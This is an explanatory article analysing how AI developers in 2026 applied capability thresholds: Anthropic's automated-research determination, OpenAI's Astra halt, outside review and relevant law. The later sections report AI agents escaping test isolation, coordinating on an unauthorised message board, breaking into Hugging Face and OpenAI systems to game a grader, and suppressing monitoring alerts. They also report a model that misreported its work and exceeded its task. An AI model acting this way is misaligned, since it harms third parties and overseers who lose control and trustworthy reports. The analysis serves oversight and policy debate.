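In its second Risk Report, in August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the blogger finds the company noticeably less confident than before and links this to the saturation of its best task-based tests. According to Zinner, Anthropic's leading indicators suggested that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The company was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but it thought AI had become a key reason the faster progress continued.

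METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR regards the threshold as an early warning, so a developer can cross it while the present danger is still small. According to Zinner, METR also reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it by July.

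In September, Anthropic estimated in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, according to Zvi. That estimate leaves open whether the pace has doubled.

In a filing for its stock market listing on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A week later, on 2 November, it wrote in another filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

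METR published its study of acceleration on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her colleagues' investigation, compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

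Anthropic announced its decision before publishing that analysis. Zinner quotes an amended filing of 10 November in which the company wrote that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic also removed the sentence about not having designated any current model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page as of 12 November. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and that further reports would follow.

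A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The model also didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff. This matches what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of the month. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he thinks models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could do so in the near future.

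Cotra and Anthropic both concluded that the company had met the threshold, but Cotra relied on METR's findings about progress up to October, while Anthropic relied on a forecast. Outsiders can't check that forecast, because the company hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

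### How the baseline and the cause change the answer

Part of this disagreement is about what to compare today's pace with. Anthropic's February policy used progress from 2018 to 2024. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Since July, Anthropic's policy has used two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without such help.

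Suppose a capability index rose by 6 points a year from 2018 to 2024 and by 10 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025, and has risen by 19 points a year since then. The 6 is made up for illustration, but the increase from 10 to 19 matches METR's estimate. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, as METR guesses, the index would now be rising by 11.8 points a year without AI.

| Comparison | Points a year needed | Met at 19? |
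|---|---|---|
| Twice the 2018–2024 pace | 12 | Yes |
| Twice the March 2024–October 2025 pace | 20 | Narrowly missed |
| Twice the present pace without AI | 23.6 | No |

With the oldest baseline, Anthropic would have passed the required pace long ago. Progress without any help from AI, at 11.8 points a year, would almost have reached that pace too. A slow baseline can therefore make ordinary improvements look like the beginning of runaway automation, unless the developer also checks what caused them.

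The newest comparison is the strictest because causes other than AI raise the bar as well as the pace. To see how much, let r be today's pace divided by the old pace, and s AI's share of the increase. The pace without AI is then 1 + (1 − s)(r − 1). Requiring r to be at least twice that gives:

r ≥ 2s / (2s − 1)

If AI causes the whole increase (s = 1), progress needs to be twice as fast as before. If AI causes 80% of it, progress needs to be about 2.7 times as fast. At 60%, it needs to be six times as fast. If AI causes half or less of the increase, no acceleration is enough.

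The result therefore depends heavily on AI's share, one of the least certain numbers in METR's study, and also on the size of the acceleration. An acceleration of 3, the top of METR's range, would meet the strictest comparison if AI's share were 80%, while 1.3, the bottom of the range, would meet only the oldest baseline.

By METR's central estimates, Anthropic had probably not quite met the July definition on observed acceleration alone. Cotra could still be right, because the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, and METR saw no major bottleneck ahead. Besides pace and cause, the definition requires that the trend seem likely to produce still greater acceleration. But the calculation helps explain why Anthropic based its determination on future models.

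METR's researchers leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July, while Cotra was writing about evidence up to October. Both could be correct if progress was speeding up over the summer.

### Google and OpenAI on AI research

Google has reached a different conclusion about its own models. According to the forecasting site FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced at the end of September, lists both of Google's critical levels for AI research as not reached. FutureSearch also considers Google well short of its alert thresholds in this area and estimates about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

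This doesn't mean that AI helps Google's researchers much less than Anthropic's. An expectation like Anthropic's wouldn't count under Google's wording. Google also gives no number for "substantially", so it could see the same twofold increase as Anthropic and reach a different answer.

OpenAI's declaration of 1 September covered only hacking. Five days later, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern". An intern is less skilled than the mid-career research engineer in OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, so the announcement doesn't show that a model has reached that threshold.

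Outsiders disagree about whether OpenAI reached its own informal milestone. FutureSearch judged the announcement against criteria that required an "autonomous" system and put the probability at 43%. OpenAI's intern works under human direction, so the answer depends largely on how much direction is compatible with autonomy. Thresholds that refer to "no human intervention" will raise the same problem.

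### What outside reviewers can do

Anthropic's policy requires external review of Risk Reports in certain circumstances. Reviewers are supposed to see an unredacted or minimally redacted report, have no major conflicts of interest, and publish a review of the company's reasoning. When Anthropic announced this in February, it said its current models didn't yet require external review but that it was running trials.

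The terms of a review affect how much it can reveal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR had a stronger position in its work on automated research, published two weeks later. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell how much they must take on trust.

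Outside review is useful because companies can miss problems in their own assessments. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company discovered between its first two Risk Reports that one of its protections against chemical and biological misuse had contained a gap for eleven months. Anthropic also acknowledged in its November filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

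But a review can also come too late. Almost four months after 15 July, METR published its view that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by that date. By then, Anthropic had trained newer models, and the review could no longer affect how it handled the ones from July.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could shorten this delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with them, and he wants legislation to include them along with testing and auditing. McCandlish says METR's study of acceleration was separate from this programme but illustrates well why evaluators need access.

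Reviewers of this kind can publish a disagreement, but they can't change the rating. A stricter system could let an outside body declare that a threshold has been crossed, or require a developer to treat a model as above the threshold whenever reviewers can't rule that out. Either change would reduce the conflict of interest, but a company might then give reviewers less information or argue over the exact wording of the definition.

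### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because it had difficulty deciding whether models had crossed thresholds. It had expected thresholds to produce agreement about risk. For example, if a model became able to help make biological weapons from start to finish, Anthropic would strengthen its own safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic says this mostly didn't happen, because models entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which they had clearly approached a threshold but nobody could be sure they had passed it.

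The main example was biology, where Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that it was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

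Anthropic says it put the relevant safeguards in place in these cases as a precaution. But its own doubts gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same. It also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. It argued that these problems together required a policy with more realistic commitments for itself and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry.

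When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, its developer should arguably err on the side of caution. Developers wrote thresholds in advance because they knew that dangerous abilities would be hard to recognise. If a model can do every task in the quick tests, the developer has lost its best evidence of safety and should prepare for the possibility that the model has crossed the threshold. Caution also makes sense whenever missing a crossing would do much more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August shows that a company can act on this reasoning before it knows whether a model has crossed a threshold.

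Anthropic accepts much of this for its own safeguards. It mainly argues that doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't persuade competitors or governments. That seems true of politics, but it is a weaker reason for loosening a commitment that binds only Anthropic. The better reason is that one company may be unable to put some of the required safeguards in place, even if everyone agreed that a model had crossed the threshold.

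The standard of treating a threshold as crossed whenever a developer can't rule it out becomes less useful as tests become saturated. The developer then can't rule out a crossing for any new model, so the standard no longer distinguishes a slightly risky model from a very dangerous one. If the required response is a complete halt, the developer will also be under great pressure to decide that it has ruled the crossing out. The standard is easier to keep if early doubts lead to modest steps, such as the sabotage reports Anthropic wrote before it thought they were required, and if the developer keeps building tests that its newest models can fail.

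## What a crossing obliges a developer to do

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer can guard it against theft, limit misuse, monitor what it does, restrict who can use it, publish an analysis of the risk, or stop work. Most of these let the company carry on with some extra work or expense. Stopping sets it back much more because rivals keep working, and developers have found it the hardest promise to keep.

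### The promised safeguards

OpenAI requires the same security controls for all of its High thresholds. Staff get access to a model only if their job requires it, more than one person approves changes to critical infrastructure, security staff are on call around the clock, and outside auditors check the arrangements. But in a report that Anthropic cites, RAND, an American research organisation, called the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions "currently not possible". RAND thought achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies.

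To limit misuse, OpenAI must be able to show that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI reports that in tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915^10). This makes the other layers very important. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers that look for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

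Monitoring the model itself is a newer and more expensive safeguard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

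An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first warning sign. Stopping it then might be soon enough to interrupt a long attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network, but too late to prevent a single destructive command. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research run's output within 35 seconds, but only after someone gives the order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

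OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the company monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Constantin reports that it hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. The same problem could arise under any policy that ties safeguards to measured ability, because a developer that underestimates a model would get no warning and would also fail to apply the safeguards.

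Agents may also attack the monitoring. The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off. Partly for this reason, developers also try to contain models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

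Restricted access was the most visible safeguard when OpenAI released Astra. A small group of testers got its advanced hacking abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop tasks unrelated to security, particularly long-running ones. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task sent by another company's software stops.

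### Which threshold calls for what

The table compares the promises for hacking and AI research. Anthropic has no hacking threshold.

| Threshold | Security against theft | Other safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking, High | "High" standard | Limits on misuse before release; protection against misaligned models before large-scale internal use | No |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | "Critical" standard, which OpenAI had not written in 2025 | Enough to minimise the risk during development as well as after release | Until OpenAI has specified the standard |
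| OpenAI, AI research, High | "High" standard | None specific to this threshold | No |
| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | As for hacking | As for hacking | As for hacking |
| Google, hacking | A recommended level | A reviewed safety case before release | Not automatic |
| Google, AI research | A recommended level, higher for automation than for acceleration | A reviewed safety case before release and before large-scale internal use | Not automatic |
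| Anthropic, AI research | Public goals, plus stronger measures recommended for the whole industry | Published risk analysis, with outside review in some circumstances | Not automatic |

The only specific requirement OpenAI sets for a model that reaches High in self-improvement is security, which mostly protects against theft, though the main dangers of a model that does AI research are sabotage and loss of control. OpenAI partly addresses these dangers elsewhere in the framework, where it proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any category.

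OpenAI's staff also write two reports for the internal committee that advises on each release, one on the model's abilities and one on its safeguards. The company publishes its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, sometimes with redactions. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, regardless of launches.

AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". For example, the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so two equally honest committees could look at the 91.5% rate in the jailbreak result and disagree about whether to approve the release or send the model back for more work.

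### How OpenAI responded to Astra

OpenAI makes the strictest promise in the table. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Its framework lists controls only for the High level.

OpenAI stopped and restarted different kinds of work over the summer of 2026. Much of it involved reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

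| Date | What OpenAI paused | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; for two weeks, reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | A more limited and secure way of running code |
| 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Astra work that met them |
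| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run |
| 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for Astra's release |

The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI followed the clause. OpenAI said it paused in response to the Hugging Face attack, which didn't involve Astra, and it might well have done so without any threshold. The restrictions announced on 7 August are more relevant, because OpenAI introduced them when it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical ability.

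### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The best case for OpenAI depends on timing. On a narrow reading, the duty to halt begins when the company determines that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI announced that determination on 1 September, and by then it had described protections against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, and had judged them sufficient. The clause requires OpenAI to specify a standard, which is much less demanding than putting every control in place. If the new controls count as a specification, OpenAI did not breach the duty to halt, and its pauses in August went further than the text required.

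The case against OpenAI starts three and a half weeks earlier. The framework requires extra safeguards and "extreme caution" once the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical. If the duty to halt also began when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical ability, some of its work in August looks like a breach. "Halt further development" most naturally means stopping all development of the model, and OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework requires a halt, which is stronger than slowing down.

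The restart on 28 August is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading. The larger runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of Astra, so it resumed work on a potentially more capable successor four days before announcing that Astra itself was Critical. OpenAI said it restarted the run only after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "specified". In September, OpenAI stated what its safeguards had to achieve, such as robustly preventing malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems. It described its measures and published some test results, but it didn't publish a Critical standard as detailed as its list of High security controls or say what results would have been too poor for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company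 was still working on a framework to codify the safety documentation it thinks training runs should have.

OpenAI may have a fuller private standard, and the clause doesn't require it to publish one. Still, outsiders can't confirm that the condition for lifting a halt has been met. The narrow reading is defensible, but it lets a company avoid the halt by specifying safeguards before it formally declares a crossing.

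OpenAI did better at serving the clause's apparent purpose, which is to prevent work on a very dangerous model from advancing faster than its protections. It made work on Astra conditional on new controls, delayed its largest run and accepted a substantial monitoring burden. It would have had little reason to do all of this if it regarded the framework as mere publicity.

The broadest stop followed an accident on 20 September, when a research model in training used a network configuration flaw to get limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. None of these steps required a new capability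 threshold.

### What happens if a rival is less careful

OpenAI's framework also contains a clause that could weaken its safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
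- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival sells an equally capable hacking model to anyone, a criminal whom OpenAI refuses will use that model instead, and OpenAI's refusals will mostly inconvenience honest customers.

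This argument works much better for misuse than for misaligned models. If a rival's agents sometimes break into other companies, OpenAI's agents would still do just as much damage, and that damage would add to the rival's. The rival's incidents therefore don't justify relaxing OpenAI's monitoring or containment during training.

The third condition also limits how far standards could fall. Suppose OpenAI is at 10 on a scale of protection and a careless rival releases a model at 4. OpenAI could come down to 5 but not to 4. If every developer followed the same rule, they couldn't keep lowering their standards in response to one another, because none could move below the others. But the least careful developer would determine how far everyone else could drop. "More protective" could also mean only slightly more protective, and OpenAI would make the comparison itself.

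When OpenAI explained Astra's release, it claimed that its safeguards were good enough in absolute terms and did not invoke this clause. But competition affects how willing a company is to stop. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

### How Anthropic ended its pause commitment

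In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up with its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its competitors do from stronger ones that it thinks would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted them. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to discuss any gap between the two.

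Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It will publicly grade its progress towards the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal is to develop a largely automated way to attack its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by staff or models.

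Anthropic mainly argues that it couldn't keep its old promise at higher safety levels without help. It activated the safeguards for its third level in May 2025 at reasonable cost, but had left the higher levels largely undefined. The strongest protections it had in mind might be impossible for one company to implement alone, as RAND's finding on security suggests. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It preferred to admit the problem and change the rules before reaching those levels.

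But the pause commitment was meant for the case Anthropic describes, in which a company can build a model but can't protect it. If no company can protect such a model alone, the old policy clearly implied waiting. Anthropic also says it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with the old policy, which supports firm requirements. A company has a much stronger reason to build a safeguard when it can't launch a product without it than when it faces embarrassment for missing a public goal.

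Anthropic could reply that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful competitors continued. The condition about a significant lead fits this reasoning, since a company that is well ahead can pause without being overtaken. But Anthropic would largely be judging its own lead, and a company that wants to continue can always find a rival that seems close. The condition should also become more demanding if using Claude internally strengthens Anthropic's lead, as the company tells investors it will.

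Anthropic still delays work by choice. In August, it said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Later in the year, it delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A voluntary delay can protect people as well as a promised one, but competitors, regulators and the public have a much harder time planning around it because they can't tell in advance what would cause it.

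### What the law requires

None of the main laws or codes sets a level of hacking or research ability at which a developer must act. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act set thresholds for computing power instead. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. These thresholds determine which models the rules cover, but the developer still decides which abilities are dangerous.

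Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their capability thresholds and what safeguards they apply. The law itself defines the catastrophic risks they must consider as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI sets a far higher bar for severe harm than the law sets for catastrophic risk.

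SB 53 also makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary promise can therefore become a legal duty once a developer includes it in its framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy may not be enforceable under California's SB 53, so a breach of OpenAI's halt clause wouldn't necessarily break that law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy.

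New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and likewise requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It lets them choose their own capability thresholds.

The EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary but which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a halt. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't yet reached, and may develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. The developer still writes the tiers and makes the initial judgement, although European regulators can question it.

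California is also testing whether older laws can restrain a developer. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office alleged in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

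According to the Associated Press, Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the alleged conduct. If the deception argument succeeds, developers would have a stronger reason to keep their promises. They would also have a reason to promise less, because a company that describes its safeguards as goals is harder to accuse of deception when it falls short.

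## Arguments for and against capability thresholds as triggers

Tying safeguards or a pause to a stated capability level has some clear advantages over deciding case by case. But OpenAI made two decisions in 2026 that had little to do with the levels it had set. It tightened its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face, although none of its models had yet been rated Critical, and it later withheld a model because of its behavior.

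### Reasons to set a trigger in advance

The Frontier Model Forum argues that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc, which makes trade-offs harder to weigh. A company that chooses a threshold early doesn't yet know which product it will delay. By August 2026, when Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level, the downsides of any delay were obvious. Staff who favoured caution could point to a rule set the previous year instead of winning the whole argument under pressure.

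A trigger also limits the overhead of protection to the models that need it. OpenAI requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitored work uses half of the company's computing power for running models, a 20% overhead on that work adds only about 10% to the total.

Publishing the trigger gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Without OpenAI's published promise to halt, critics could not argue that it restarted its largest training run too early. The trigger also gives the company a deadline for building safeguards.

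### What worked for Anthropic

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic concludes that its own policy's internal deadline worked, citing its filters for biological and chemical content.

Anthropic also thinks its public standard influenced others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, some companies built filters like Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union began to require companies to publish frameworks. It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic's, so it may already have been working on it.

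Anthropic had much less success in using thresholds to persuade others that the risks were real. Agreeing on commitments before the pressure arrived had mixed results. The commitments held where Anthropic had also worked out its response. But it had left the safeguards for its higher levels mostly undefined, hoping that governments would be helping by the time models reached them, and it changed its commitments when that help didn't come. This suggests that a threshold is much less likely to survive without a worked-out response.

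### Whether the trigger comes too late

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws described earlier, with fewer safeguards than it gives its products. Agents meant to be isolated instead exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

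| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for others on a shared internal service, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service |
| 4–8 July | The service fails under heavy agent activity; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes hacking tests; agents reach the internet again |
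| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own networks and gain administrator access to a research cluster |
| 19–20 July | A security alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most agents already had the right answer, but reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

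An internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1 did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI had classified its earlier systems as High for hacking. Sol was presumably one of them. In its account, OpenAI describes IM1 as comparable in scale to Sol but doesn't give it a rating. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September, so neither model had that rating in July.

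Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models rated High need safeguards before deployment, but only those rated Critical also need them during development. IM1 was still in testing, so a High rating wouldn't by itself have required the monitoring that was missing.

The incident therefore supports the objection that triggers come too late, at least as OpenAI had set them. One could also argue that IM1 should have counted as Critical, because its agents found and used unknown flaws in real systems with nobody directing them, which is close to the wording of that level. But many agents pooled their work over several days, and they didn't necessarily show that they could attack "many" hardened, critical systems.

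Even with a lower threshold, safeguards that depend on a test's result would not be in place during the test itself. OpenAI, for example, was running ExploitGym to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they needed. A developer can avoid this problem by assuming that an untested model is at least as capable as its strongest predecessor and protecting the test accordingly. OpenAI's new monitoring rule works similarly. It is still a capability trigger, but it applies during training and testing, and at a lower level than Critical.

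Some of the failure had little to do with thresholds, since an earlier trigger wouldn't help much if the people who saw the evidence didn't pass it on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May.

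### Whether risk rises in steps

Models improve gradually, so risk may not jump at the level a company chooses as its threshold. Suppose a company rates hacking ability from 0 to 100 and requires strong safeguards at 60. A model at 59 is almost as dangerous as one at 60 but gets much weaker protection, while a model at 95 gets the same protection as the one at 60. Extra thresholds at 40 and 80 would reduce these mismatches, but the company would have more safeguards to define and more borderline cases to judge.

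A model's ability also depends on how people run it. OpenAI found that agents using a very large amount of reasoning drove most of the July incident, and that sharing discoveries let them do far more than any agent could alone. A model might be below a threshold in a short test by itself but above it as part of a large group, a difference that a single rating for the model doesn't show.

But many of a company's decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to release a model or connect it to the internet. The law draws somewhat arbitrary lines for similar reasons. A driver just over the alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but police need a limit they can enforce.

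The objection is much stronger against a policy with one high threshold and few precautions below it. A developer can increase some safeguards gradually, such as the computing power it uses for monitoring. It could start these early and reserve thresholds for measures that are harder to apply gradually, such as halting a training run.

### Whether developers can move the line

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI announced it would rewrite its framework less than two weeks after concluding that Astra might be Critical. A developer that defines a threshold and also judges whether its own models meet it can avoid an inconvenient result by changing either the definition or the judgement.

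Commercial pressure makes this more worrying. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Outside testing is also uneven. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology and hacking but none for AI self-improvement.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold. The July incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's protection of models during testing, and a ban on revisions would have made that gap harder to close. A company could tighten its rules immediately but apply any looser threshold only to models whose training starts after outsiders have reviewed the change. This would prevent it from loosening a threshold just because a finished model had reached it.

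Even without such a rule, readers can compare published versions of a policy and object to the changes. They have a much harder time noticing when a company that decides each case privately changes its standards.

### Whether one company's restraint matters

Holding back a skilled hacking model does less good if criminals can use a rival company's. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon reach abilities comparable to those in the July incident. One company's restraint may therefore only delay misuse, and that delay does little good unless defenders use it to fix flaws, perhaps with restricted access to the model.

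This objection mostly fails when a company's own models cause the damage. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face whatever other companies did. Axios reported that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests, and Anthropic could also have prevented any such breaches by itself.

One company's restraint can also spread, as Anthropic thinks it did after 2023. But a safety policy or content filter is fairly easy for a rival to copy, while a rival that joined a long pause could lose customers and market position. Anthropic's experience is therefore weak evidence that rivals would follow a company that paused. The objection remains serious for long pauses by a company with close competitors.

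### Whether ability predicts behaviour

The July attack depended on what the agents tended to do as well as on their hacking skill. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software, a difference that a rating of the model's ability would not show.

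Even a hundredfold reduction in breakout attempts might not be enough at a large company. Suppose the extra protections cut the share of runs in which agents try to break out from 10% to 0.1%. In 10,000 runs, the company should still expect about 10 attempts, down from about 1,000.

Behaviour also varied between agents in similar situations. Some found the message board, described the activity there as unethical and refused to join in. Another paused because its planned action was unauthorised, then carried on after a second agent posted "GO" on the board.

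OpenAI had anticipated part of this problem in 2025. Its research categories include "Long-range Autonomy" and "Undermining Safeguards", which both fit the July incident well. But unlike OpenAI's tracked categories, these don't have the High and Critical levels that trigger safeguards.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of a decision based on behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to launch the model in October 2026 but held it back after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and communicating with users about its work.

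None of these reasons involves a new level of ability. OpenAI had already given the earlier Astra its highest rating for hacking, Critical, so its hacking ratings couldn't have distinguished a well-behaved successor from a badly behaved one.

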